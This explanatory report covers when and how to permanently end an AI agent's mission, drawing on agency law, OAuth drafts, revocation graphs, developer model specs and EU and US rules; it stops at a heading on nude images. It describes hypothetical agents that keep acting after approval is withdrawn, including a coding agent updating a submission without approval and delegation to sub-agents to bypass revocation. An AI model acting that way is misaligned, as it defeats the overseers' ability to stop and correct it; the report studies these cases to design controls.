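# When to end an AI agent's mission for good, and what a restart should require

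## What it means to end an AI agent's mission

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose its next step and then carries out that step in other systems. It might search a database, send an email, change a file or make a payment. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, but an agent works from instructions in everyday language and chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list everything it will do in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents by their ability to act on such decisions, which excludes chatbots that only produce text.

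*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public code repositories that found 177,436 tools for agents, all dating from November 2024 to February 2026. A growing share of these tools make changes rather than just look up information.

Most agents work for somebody else, who may at some point want the work to end for good. Permission to do it can outlast the program, so switching off the program is not enough to end the work.

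### Mission, mandate and authority

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the mandate is the permission the principal grants. A mission is a task with a purpose, limits and an end date that someone with the right to do so has approved for the agent. Its legitimacy comes only from a mandate. The approver is the accountable person who approved the mission, who may be the principal or someone else, such as an administrator.

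In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent that reconciles its third-quarter invoices by comparing each one with the accounts and correcting the differences. The agent may read the invoices and post journal entries (corrections in the ledger) of up to $500 each. It delegates the reading to a sub-agent, a second agent that works under part of the first one's authority. Each agent shows the accounting system an access token, a digital pass that lasts 300 seconds before the agent has to fetch a new one. The mission expires on 31 December 2026. The company is the principal, and its finance manager is the approver.

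The figures come from a sample mission that illustrates the proposal in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026). OAuth is the standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. The proposal would add a lasting record of the task the user approved.

Operational authority is everything the agent may do under its mission and is technically able to do. Permission and ability can differ. In McGuinness's design, for example, the accounting system itself has to read the $500 limit and refuse larger entries. A system that checks only the token's broad label, which allows the holder to write journal entries, would accept an entry for $50,000 even though the agent's mission doesn't permit it.

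A valid token is also weaker evidence than it looks because it can show that a request came from the invoice agent without showing that the finance manager's approval covers it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may make it. After reviewing 89 sources, they concluded that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human principal, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

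### Four things that can end separately

If the company says it has shut down the invoice agent, it may have retired the model, stopped the running process, revoked the agent's identity and credentials, or ended the mission. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

The model is the trained system that does the reasoning. Thousands of agents at different companies may share it, so ending one company's mission does not affect the model. Losing a model doesn't have to end a mission either, because if the provider retires a version, the company can switch the agent to its replacement and carry on with the same invoices. *Sessions Are Not Missions*, an essay on McGuinness's blog, lists model upgrades and process restarts among the interruptions that agent software can survive. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out a person's wishes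 after death, likewise treats the model as a replaceable interpreter of fixed, signed instructions. Both clearly separate the mission from the model as a matter of design, but neither offers evidence that a mission approved with one model is still safe with another.

The running process is the program executing on a computer, with its task list, open connections and record of the conversation so far. Engineers want the process to survive accidents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, keeps an agent's identity separate from any running copy so that the agent can restart or move to another machine with its authority intact. This is sensible when a server crashes, but it is a problem when somebody stopped the process on purpose and assumed that the work was over.

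*Sessions Are Not Missions* gives a hypothetical case of this. A coding agent has approval to build a new login feature. It works for an hour, starts a sub-agent to repair tests and submits its changes for review. A reviewer then spots a risky database change, and the company withdraws its approval in its governance system. The software that runs the agent never receives notice of the withdrawal. It still has the workspace, the task list and the tokens, so it resumes the next morning, and the agent updates the submission without approval. The essay proposes that the software check, each time it resumes, whether the mission is still active and whether the next step falls within it.

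An agent's identity is the account by which other systems identify it, and its credentials are the tokens, keys and certificates it uses to prove that it may act. Credentials change during normal work while the mission continues. The invoice agent, for example, uses a dozen tokens an hour if it works without a break. Revoking one of those tokens does not revoke the mission, because under McGuinness's proposal the agent could obtain another while its mission stayed active.

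Closing the whole account goes further, but it can still leave a mission active. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes a final "archived" state in which an agent's identity permanently loses its authority and its record remains for auditors. In McGuinness's proposal, however, a mission leaves the active state only when someone revokes it or its end date passes. The two proposals are separate, so a company that archived the invoice agent's identity and did nothing else could still have an active mission, possibly with a sub-agent working under it.

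An agent's memory can also remain after its mission ends. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, retiring an agent removes its ability to run and its authority, but its inbox and stored memory stay until the operator clears them in a later step.

Ending the mission withdraws the reason for all the activity, but does not stop all of it at once. Suppose the sub-agent gets a fresh token at 10:00:00 and the finance manager revokes the mission ten seconds later. From then on, the authorization server must refuse to issue new tokens, but any system that checks only the token will still treat the existing one as valid until 10:05:00. McGuinness accepts that gap to keep the design simple, and recommends short token lifetimes or a live check of the mission's status to anyone who needs a faster cutoff.

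### The ways a mission can stop

Stopping does not always mean ending. Some stops leave the same mission in existence, ready to continue under its original approval.

| How the mission stops | Can the same mission resume? | Who may decide that? |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | No | The agent reports that the task is done, and the keeper of the mission record confirms it |
| Expiry | No | The approver, in advance, by agreeing to an end date |
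| Narrowing | It carries on with fewer permissions | The approver |
| Suspension | Yes | An administrator or an automatic risk alarm pauses it; an administrator or the approver resumes it |
| Quarantine | Only after an investigation has cleared it | Security staff impose it; specially authorised administrators lift it |
| Termination | No | The principal, the approver or an administrator |

Suspension and quarantine are easy to confuse because the agent is idle in both, but suspension is an administrative pause, while quarantine blocks all access and freezes the records during an investigation. Kushwaha proposes quarantine as a state for agent identities, arguing that a compromised agent can keep acting at machine speed while people decide how to respond, and that investigators need the agent's record exactly as it stood when the problem was discovered. Applying quarantine to missions as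 well as identities goes slightly beyond Kushwaha's draft.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, another essay on McGuinness's blog, describes seven mission states, including two for missions that are awaiting approval or have failed to get it. McGuinness's formal proposal has only three (active, revoked and expired) and leaves suspension and completion to an optional add-on. Hardt (2026) also uses the word "mission" in a separate proposal, *AAuth Mission*, in which the agent proposes its work and a Mission Authority approves it. According to McGuinness's essay, missions in Hardt's wider AAuth system are either active or terminated.

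Suppose the invoice agent finishes its last invoice on 20 November. Under the three-state version, nothing marks the mission as complete, so it stays active for almost six more weeks, with permission to post journal entries, unless somebody remembers to revoke it. The approved task may well include a sentence such as "all Q3 invoices reconciled", but that sentence is for people to read and has no effect on the agent's permissions.

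### What law and standards cover so far

In early December 2026, public sources showed no law or adopted standard that sets out the whole procedure for AI agents, from the grounds for termination through the stop to a restart. Older rules, voluntary guidance and drafts each cover part of it.

The oldest part of this meaning comes from the common law of agency, under which a principal ends the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes applying that rule to AI agents through contracts. The parties would agree beforehand on a legal "kill switch" that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked authority, including those of sub-agents. Where a full stop would cause serious loss, they could agree to narrow the agent's scope instead. Revocation is useful because it has legal effect whether or not the agent cooperates. It settles the legal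 status of anything the agent attempts afterwards, but the company still needs a technical control to prevent the attempt.

Official guidance in the United States is recent and voluntary. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported in October that the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency had listed ten practices, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. These practices concern incidents, but a mission may also need to end when nothing has gone wrong technically, for example because the manager who granted it has left. NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out principles in the second post of a blog series.

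Technical standards are further off. The proposals by McGuinness and Kushwaha are both Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. These drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. The IETF's OAuth group has added authorization for automated agents to its work program. The minutes of its 1 June meeting record one participant's count of 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, an "overwhelming amount" (IETF, 2026). In July, Kushwaha reported knowing of no equivalent for AI agents of ISO/IEC 24760-1, the international standard that describes the life of an identity record from creation to archive.

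A company that terminates an agent's mission today therefore mostly follows its own rules. It can borrow from the drafts, but none of them is the accepted way to do it.

### Three grounds for termination, and the restart

A mission should end permanently if its mandate is gone, its purpose is forbidden, or its purpose is corrupted beyond repair. The mandate is gone when the principal has withdrawn it or when whoever gave it no longer has the standing to give it. The purpose is forbidden when a law or another binding rule prohibits the task, no matter who approved it. The purpose is corrupted beyond repair when the agent has come to pursue something other than the approved task and nobody can restore it to a state that people have good reason to trust.

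Any of these can leave useful work unfinished. The company in the example will still want its invoices reconciled. Restarting the work is a separate decision from the shutdown, though the company will be tempted to treat it as the last step. Terminating the mission requires a finding about the old authority, while a restart requires someone to grant new authority and have grounds for doing so. Since termination is final, the work can return to an agent only under a successor mission, a separately approved mission that takes up what the terminated one left. Before it begins, the successor has to pass a new validation, which is the full process of review, testing and approval. The company may also decide to give the remaining invoices to a bookkeeper.

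## Ending a mission because its mandate has gone

A mandate can end when the principal withdraws it, its end date passes, the task is finished or has lost its point, or the principal dies or dissolves. It may also turn out that the mandate never existed because the approver had no right to approve it. Any of these can happen when the agent has done nothing wrong. If the company drops the project, the invoice agent's mission has to end even if the agent is matching every invoice correctly.

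Once the mandate has gone, nothing authorizes the mission to resume. If the principal then decides it should continue, they are granting a new mandate. Suspending the mission makes sense only while someone checks whether the mandate has really gone.

### How agency law ends an agent's authority

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has rules for most of these cases. Judges often rely on the usual summary of the American rules, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), though it is not a statute. It starts with actual authority, which an agent has if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. The test applies to each act separately, so authority an agent had in October can be gone in November.

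A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. If the company has signed a one-year contract for the invoice agent, it may owe money for leaving early, but the contract does not preserve the agent's authority. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. This rule sensibly protects human agents, who should not be blamed for following instructions that the principal cancelled without telling them.

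If the principal and agent agreed on an end date, the agent's authority ends on that date. If the task is finished or has become pointless, the end is harder to identify, because the principal may not have announced it. In that case, authority ends when the circumstances should lead a reasonable agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. For example, a human bookkeeper who hears that the auditors have closed the third-quarter accounts should stop posting corrections to them without waiting to be told.

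When an individual principal dies, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death. When a company begins a process that leads to its own dissolution, its agents' authority ends unless another law provides otherwise, and the American Law Institute does not make this conditional on notice. A liquidator who still wants the invoices reconciled should therefore give the agent a new mandate instead of relying on the old one. If a principal loses mental capacity, the agent also loses authority to do what the principal can no longer do, unless a written instrument provides for that authority to survive. Somebody who sets up an AI agent to pay their household bills in old age might want such an instrument.

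If the company never allowed a manager to approve agents, an agent approved by that manager never had a mandate, because actual authority has to begin with some word or act of the principal. The company therefore needs to review every journal entry the agent has posted since its first day, whereas entries posted before an ordinary withdrawal remain authorised.

The case is easier when a manager who had the right to approve the mission leaves the company. The company is the principal and still exists, so the departure does not by itself end the mandate. But it leaves no one accountable for the mission, and the company may decide to withdraw the mandate for that reason.

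A person revoking a mandate should check for one exception, a power given to protect the person who holds it. For example, a borrower may give a lender the power to sell some property if the loan goes unpaid. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the borrower cannot revoke that power. It ends when the debt is paid, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. If the lender runs the sale through an AI agent, the borrower is not that agent's principal and cannot end its mission.

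### Outsiders who have had no notice

Suppose the company had told its suppliers that the invoice agent could agree to small corrections by email. On Monday the finance manager revokes the agent's mission but forgets to disable its email account. On Tuesday the agent concedes $400 to a supplier who hasn't been told about the revocation.

The agent had no actual authority to do this, but it may have had apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act because of something the principal said or did. It continues after actual authority ends, until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. If the invoice agent were a human employee, the supplier could probably hold the company to the $400.

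A related rule applies when a principal knows that outsiders wrongly believe an agent has authority and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them. The principal can then be liable to an outsider who justifiably acts on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. The company therefore needs a list of the people the agent has dealt with, and someone has to write to them, because revoking the agent's tokens in the accounting system doesn't notify suppliers.

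It is not settled whether courts would apply these rules to software in the same way. The American Law Institute's definition of apparent authority covers "an agent or other actor", which leaves open whether a program counts. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites one related decision, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case did not concern withdrawn authority, but a company would be unwise to rely on getting out of a concession by blaming the agent that made it.

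Outsiders also include the platforms an agent works on. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that users should have a right to operate their own accounts through an agent, provided among other things that they can revoke the arrangement. The proposal rests on an economic model, not on existing law. Under it, a platform could still refuse an agent that carried on after the user revoked the arrangement. The agent could also never do more than the user could, so it would lose any permission the user lost.

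### Where the analogy with software fails

Under the traditional definition, agency is a relationship between two persons, and the agent must consent to it. Software is not a person and its consent has no legal effect, so an "AI agent" is not automatically an agent in the legal sense. Agency law is still a useful source of questions, and legal scholars have largely used it that way.

Noam Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses the principal-agent framework to identify three problems: the agent knows things the principal does not, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. The article calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable. A reviewer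 on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, takes the article to show that agency frameworks "hit a wall" with non-human entities, and asks whether disloyalty in software is anything more than a badly defined objective or a sloppy prompt.

These doubts matter for termination because the old rule on notice depends on what the agent knows, and the old rule on changed circumstances depends on what the agent should conclude. A company can reasonably drop the notice rule for its own software. A program has no reputation or savings to protect, so there is little reason to treat it as authorised until it has read the message. The rule on changed circumstances is worth keeping, but somebody other than the agent should apply it, because a language model may never learn that the auditors have closed the accounts, or may have this in its records and carry on anyway.

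Control over an AI agent is also more spread out than control over a human agent. *AI Agents are not ready* describes this as layered control, in which several parties can build in preferences that conflict with the user's, and concludes that the analogy with human agency is "harder to sustain" for AI. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science has solid methods for dealing with incomplete instructions but has neglected loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with. The supplier with the $400 email is one of those third parties, and a well-designed token system can cut the agent off from the ledger without anyone having considered the supplier.

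*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes carrying the legal rules over into software through the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system as a legal object attached to an identified person or company. Contract terms written in a form that software can evaluate would then apply to each act as it happens. According to the paper, present protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it, a gap that matters when an approval was bad. The paper also argues from negligence law that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some means of revoking its authority, because the danger of agents exceeding their instructions is now well known. This is an argument about how courts should reason, and the paper cites no ruling that supports it. The paper lists participants outside the framework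 among its limits, and a supplier who never joined the registry, for example, would still have to judge the agent by its emails.

### How a mission record can end with the mandate

McGuinness's proposal for OAuth addresses the narrower problem of making the agent's supply of tokens depend on an approval that somebody can withdraw. It is the first version of an individual Internet-Draft and lapses on 7 January 2027 unless McGuinness renews it. It is still worth following in detail because it turns a mandate into a record with a definite state.

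For the invoice agent, the process would run as follows.

1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a proposal containing the goal, the systems it needs, the limits and the end date. The server treats all of it as untrusted.
2. The server works out specific permissions from the proposal under the company's own policy. Here they are to read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September, and to post journal entries of up to $500.
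3. The server verifies the finance manager's identity and checks that this person may approve for the company. It then displays the permissions themselves. Displaying only the goal is not enough, since "reconcile Q3 invoices" does not tell the manager what the agent will be able to do.
4. When the manager agrees, the server creates the mission record in the state "active". The record names the principal, the approver and the agent, and includes two digital fingerprints that would expose any later change to the task or the permissions. After this, only the state can change.
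5. Each time the agent asks for a token, the server looks up the record and refuses unless the state is "active".

The other two states, "revoked" and "expired", are final. Optional companion specifications can define more states, and one adds a suspended state, but software must treat any value other than "active" as a refusal, including values it does not recognise. This is a sound choice because an older system that does not support suspension will still stop a suspended agent. The server must also check the state and issue the token as a single operation, so that it cannot issue a token after it has recorded a revocation.

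A token can remain valid for some minutes after a mission is revoked, but not after the mission expires, because no token may have an end time later than the mission's own. The invoice agent's mission ends at 23:59:59 on 31 December, so a token it fetches at 23:58:00 that day expires by then instead of lasting the usual five minutes.

A mission can also run out of tokens before it expires. The sample mission allows 200 rounds of issuing tokens. At a dozen rounds an hour, the agent would use them up in less than 17 hours of continuous work. The server would then refuse to issue more, but the record would still read "active", so anyone relying on it would believe the mandate was in use.

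The principal, the approver or an administrator can revoke the mission by identifying themselves to the server and giving the mission's reference number. They do not need to hold any of its tokens. In ordinary OAuth, a program cancels a token by presenting it to the server. That works when a program has finished with its own token, but it is a poor way to end a mandate, because the finance manager never has the agent's tokens. If revocation required them, only the agent's own software could end the mission, and that might be the software the manager wants to stop. A mission with no live token would also stay open because nobody could close it. The reference number gives no access by itself, so it can safely appear in logs and emails.

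The draft does not specify what the request to revoke looks like. Each company would have to build its own way to make the request and make sure that the right people can find it.

The ways in which a mandate can end do not all reach the record by themselves:

| What has happened | Effect on the authority under agency law | Effect on the mission record in McGuinness's draft |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager withdraws approval for the company | Ends once the agent has notice | "Revoked" when the server accepts the request |
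| The end date passes | Ends as agreed | "Expired" automatically |
| The task is finished or pointless | Ends once a reasonable agent would conclude that the company no longer wants it | Stays "active" until somebody revokes it or it expires |
| The company begins to dissolve | Ends, unless another law provides otherwise | Stays "active" until somebody revokes it or it expires |
| The manager never had the right to approve | Never existed | The server should have refused; if it did not, the record stays "active" until somebody revokes it or it expires |

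A company that adopted the draft would therefore need people or systems to watch for events that the server cannot see. Because the draft lets either a person or a policy revoke a mission, the company could set a policy that revokes the mission when the quarter's accounts are closed. It would have to choose these events when it approved the mission, while someone was still thinking about the work's purpose.

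Bad approvals remain the weakest point. McGuinness requires the server to check the approver's right against local policy, but leaves it to other systems to record where that right came from. An auditor could see that the finance manager approved the mission, but not why the manager was allowed to. The record also has room for only one approver, so a company that requires two signatures must keep the second elsewhere. Nobody can change the approver's name afterwards, so if the manager leaves, a company that wants a serving employee accountable for every mission has to revoke the mission and approve a new one, which agency law does not require.

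### Whose authority ends when one delegation does

A company often withdraws only one delegation within a mission instead of ending the whole mission. It then has to work out which other agents lose their authority as a result.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow from the agent that grants authority to the agent that receives it. The starting point, or root, is a source of authority that everyone involved already trusts. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid arrows leads to it from a root. Write reach(G) for all the points that such chains reach in the graph G. When somebody withdraws a delegation e, the agents that should lose their authority are

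reach(G) minus reach(G without e).

In words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation.

Suppose the invoice mission grows. The company, the root R, authorises the invoice agent A. Agent A delegates to B, which reads scanned invoices, and to C, which reads electronic ones. Both B and C use D, which looks up supplier names. The arrows are R to A, A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D.

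The scanner software proves unreliable, so the company withdraws the delegation from A to B. Before the withdrawal, the chains reach R, A, B, C and D. Afterwards they reach all of these except B, so only B stops. D continues because it still has its chain through C. A simple cascade would end B and everything below it, including D. The electronic invoices would then stall as well, although nobody had withdrawn anything from C.

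If the company withdraws the delegation from A to C on the same afternoon, that withdrawal taken alone ends only C, just as the earlier one ended only B. A system that calculated each result separately and added them together would stop B and C but leave D running, even though no chain reaches D any longer and it should stop too. Liu and colleagues therefore require systems to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company revokes the mission itself, which removes the arrow from R to A, all four agents lose their authority.

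Organisational boundaries cause the opposite error. If D belonged to another company and its only chain ran through C, a cascade limited to the first company's records would stop C but leave D running.

To see how often a simple cascade goes wrong, the team ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, for a total of 500 recorded runs. In 13 of the 25 combinations, some agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 cases across the runs, a shared agent still had another valid source, and the cascade ended the agent every time, while the VERA rule preserved it. The cascade did more damage in artificial networks of 100 to 2,000 agents, where it wrongly ended about 6 to 80 agents on average per withdrawal, depending on the network. These are replays and stress tests, so they show that the error is easy to make but not how common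 it is in working companies.

The rule suits only arrangements in which one valid source of authority is enough. If company policy says that both B and C must approve D's work, losing either should stop D, but the rule would let it continue. Each permission also needs its own graph. If B and C both gave D permission to read supplier records, but only B gave it permission to correct them, then once B has gone D may go on reading but must stop correcting. Finally, a surviving chain should not be used to keep an agent running when the objection is to the agent itself. If D has been leaking data, the company should end D directly, however many valid chains still lead to it.

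### What developers tell their models to do

Servers and graphs work from outside the model. Developers also write guidelines for how their models should treat instructions. These guidelines matter when an agent finds signs that its mandate has gone but nobody has updated the server yet.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and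 new texts and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

The chain of command leaves little room for an agent to continue because it thinks the work is worthwhile. In March, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow the chain's applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. This would give an invoice agent no permission to keep reconciling accounts after the company had withdrawn its approval, even if the agent believed tidy accounts were valuable.

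Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI wants its models to actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, to flag evidence that somebody has compromised their oversight, and not to get round a prohibition by delegating. After a revocation, then, the invoice agent should not ask a sub-agent to post the last few entries, even if the sub-agent's token is valid for another three minutes. The finance manager has no guarantee that a particular model will behave as OpenAI wants, so the server has to refuse the token in any case.

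The Spec and agency law differ when the principal has said nothing. Under agency law, a human agent who can see that the principal would no longer agree has lost the authority to act. Under the Spec, a model that suspects the user would not endorse a request on reflection should check with the user, and should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. The invoice agent can satisfy both if it stops posting entries, reports that the accounts appear to be closed, and waits for an answer, but not if it keeps posting while it waits. A company can settle the matter in the mission's instructions by telling the agent to pause whenever it has reason to doubt that anyone still wants the work.

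Developers differ in how much they rely on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. A company that moves its agent from one developer's model to another's should therefore retest how the agent responds when its approval disappears halfway through a task.

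## Ending a mission because its purpose is forbidden

Although the finance manager can end a lawful mission by withdrawing approval, no approval from the manager makes an unlawful mission legitimate. If the company tells its invoice agent to hide income from the tax authority, the mission has to end, even though the right person approved it and still wants the work done.

Sometimes a mission's goal is lawful but the agent's means are not. Suppose an agent reconciles a company's invoices correctly, but by reading suppliers' bank records that the company has no right to see. The company may still reconcile its invoices without those records. A goal can also be unlawful only in a particular setting. Audit rules generally bar an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company that it audits, so an agent that the company could lawfully run could be unlawful for its auditor to run.

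### Separating the forbidden part

Some of the work can survive if the approver would have approved the mission without its forbidden part. In that case, the approver may approve the narrower mission afresh. Otherwise, the work ends along with the original mission.

The tax mission fails this test because nothing is left of it once the agent stops hiding income. The mission that used bank records passes because the agent can compare invoices with the ledger without using those records, and the finance manager wanted that comparison from the start. The audit firm has to give up the bookkeeping, but the company could approve its own mission to do it.

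The old mission stops even when it passes the test, because the approver agreed to its goal, means and limits together, and under McGuinness's draft nobody can edit the permissions afterwards. An approval that covered something unlawful also suggests that nobody checked the law properly, so someone should check the remaining parts before the work resumes.

When a court strikes out part of a law or contract, lawyers ask a similar question, known as severability, about whether the rest can remain in force. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets out the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) rules for US federal agencies, applies this idea to its own rules in a footnote. If a court blocks one of them, OMB wants the others to stay in force because each serves an independent purpose and can function without the rest. Those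 are also good conditions for continuing the remainder of a mission when part of it is forbidden.

What an approver wrote when they approved the mission, especially the stated goal and the results they asked to see, is better evidence of what they wanted than what they say after learning that the mission is unlawful. By then they will be tempted to say they only wanted the harmless part.

### What the EU prohibits

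Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits ten practices. The first eight in this table have been prohibited since 2 February 2025 and the last two since 2 December 2026. The right-hand column, which has no legal force, is a rough guide to which part of a mission is at fault.

| Practice | Usual fault |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | Means |
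| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | Means |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Goal |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Means |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | Means |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Setting |
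| Using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, sexual orientation or similar traits | Goal |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | Setting |
| Making realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Goal |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Goal |

The Act treats a much larger group of systems as high-risk, including many that employers, schools and border authorities use. Companies may supply and use these systems if they meet duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight, so a high-risk purpose is not forbidden. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties through an amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the Official Journal. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's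 Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay also affects the duty to take faulty systems out of use. Article 20 applies when a provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act. The provider must then correct the system, withdraw it from supply, disable it or recall it from customers. The EU postponed this part of the Act, so no provider owes this duty under the Act in December 2026. The prohibitions in Article 5 don't depend on Article 20. They generally forbid both supplying and using a system for a listed practice, so the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each stop without waiting for an order.

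If they don't stop, a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules, can order a company to bring a system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's AI Office has the same powers over systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

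A company that buys an agent from an unrelated supplier normally answers to its national authority, even if the AI Office supervises the supplier. The company and the supplier could therefore face separate investigations over the same mission.

### What US agencies have to stop, and what the FTC has had deleted

Vought's memorandum binds federal agencies but not private companies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to housing and credit. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and offer affected people a human review. If a use doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty applies only to the AI function, so an agency could switch off an AI ranking of benefit claims and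 keep the claims database running.

The memorandum mostly requires what this report calls suspension. An agency stops the use until it has fixed the problem, and must end it for good only if it cannot properly reduce the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) still refers agencies to the memorandum's requirements.

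The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used consumer protection law to deal with private companies' models that remain after the conduct that produced them has ended. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about face recognition and about keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses under another name. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos, along with the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement to delete the models and algorithms an "important course correction".

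The FTC's order against Everalbum addressed the company's means rather than its goal. Everalbum could still offer face recognition to users who expressly consented, but it could not keep what it had built from the old photos. An operator that ends an agent's mission because its means were forbidden should also check whether anyone trained a model on the data, since revoking the agent's tokens would leave that model available for the next mission. The FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models in 2023, but these orders bind only the companies they name.

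### Company rules and suppliers' policies

A mission can also break a rule that isn't law. The operator may have its own AI policy, and suppliers of AI models generally set usage policies that their customers accept by contract.

The US Department of Homeland Security has an internal policy of this kind. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the version in effect since September bars staff from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or to predict people's emotional state or future behaviour. But it also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He also objected that the waiver needs no independent review or expiry date.

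Bowman's objection is good, though the directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. No internal waiver can lift a legal prohibition. If an internal rule forbids a mission's purpose, the approver had no right to approve the mission unless someone with the power to waive the rule had already waived it. An operator that allows waivers should have someone other than the approver grant them, each for a named mission and with an end date.

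A supplier's policy applies only to the use of its own models. If the policy forbids automated debt collection, the company can't run a debt collection agent on that supplier's model, but may be able to run it lawfully on another supplier's. The company should check the policy before approving the mission. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, OMB's December memorandum requires vendors to give US agencies their acceptable use policies.

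If a supplier finds a breach and cuts off access to the model, the company still has to revoke the agent's credentials for its own systems and close the mission record.

### Who can appeal

The right to object depends on who imposed the stop.

| Who imposed the stop | Who can object | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A national market surveillance authority | The provider or deployer | The authority, then the national courts |
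| The EU AI Office | The provider or deployer | The AI Office, then the Court of Justice of the EU |
| The FTC | The company named in the order | The FTC and the federal courts, though a company that settles normally gives up court review |
| A US agency that discontinues its own AI use | The memorandum creates no right to have the use continue | Nobody under the memorandum |
| The operator, under its own policy | The approver, if the policy allows it | Whoever the policy names, such as the chief AI officer at DHS |
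| A model supplier | The customer | Whoever the contract names, if anyone |

The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before making a finding of non-compliance, and the company may see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The company can also offer binding commitments, which may close the case without a finding of non-compliance. An appeal to the Court of Justice does not suspend a decision unless the Court orders a suspension, so the mission should stay stopped during the appeal.

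People affected by a mission have different ways to object. In the EU, someone who thinks a system breaks the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Under Vought's memorandum, a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision should have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

### An agent that produces nude images

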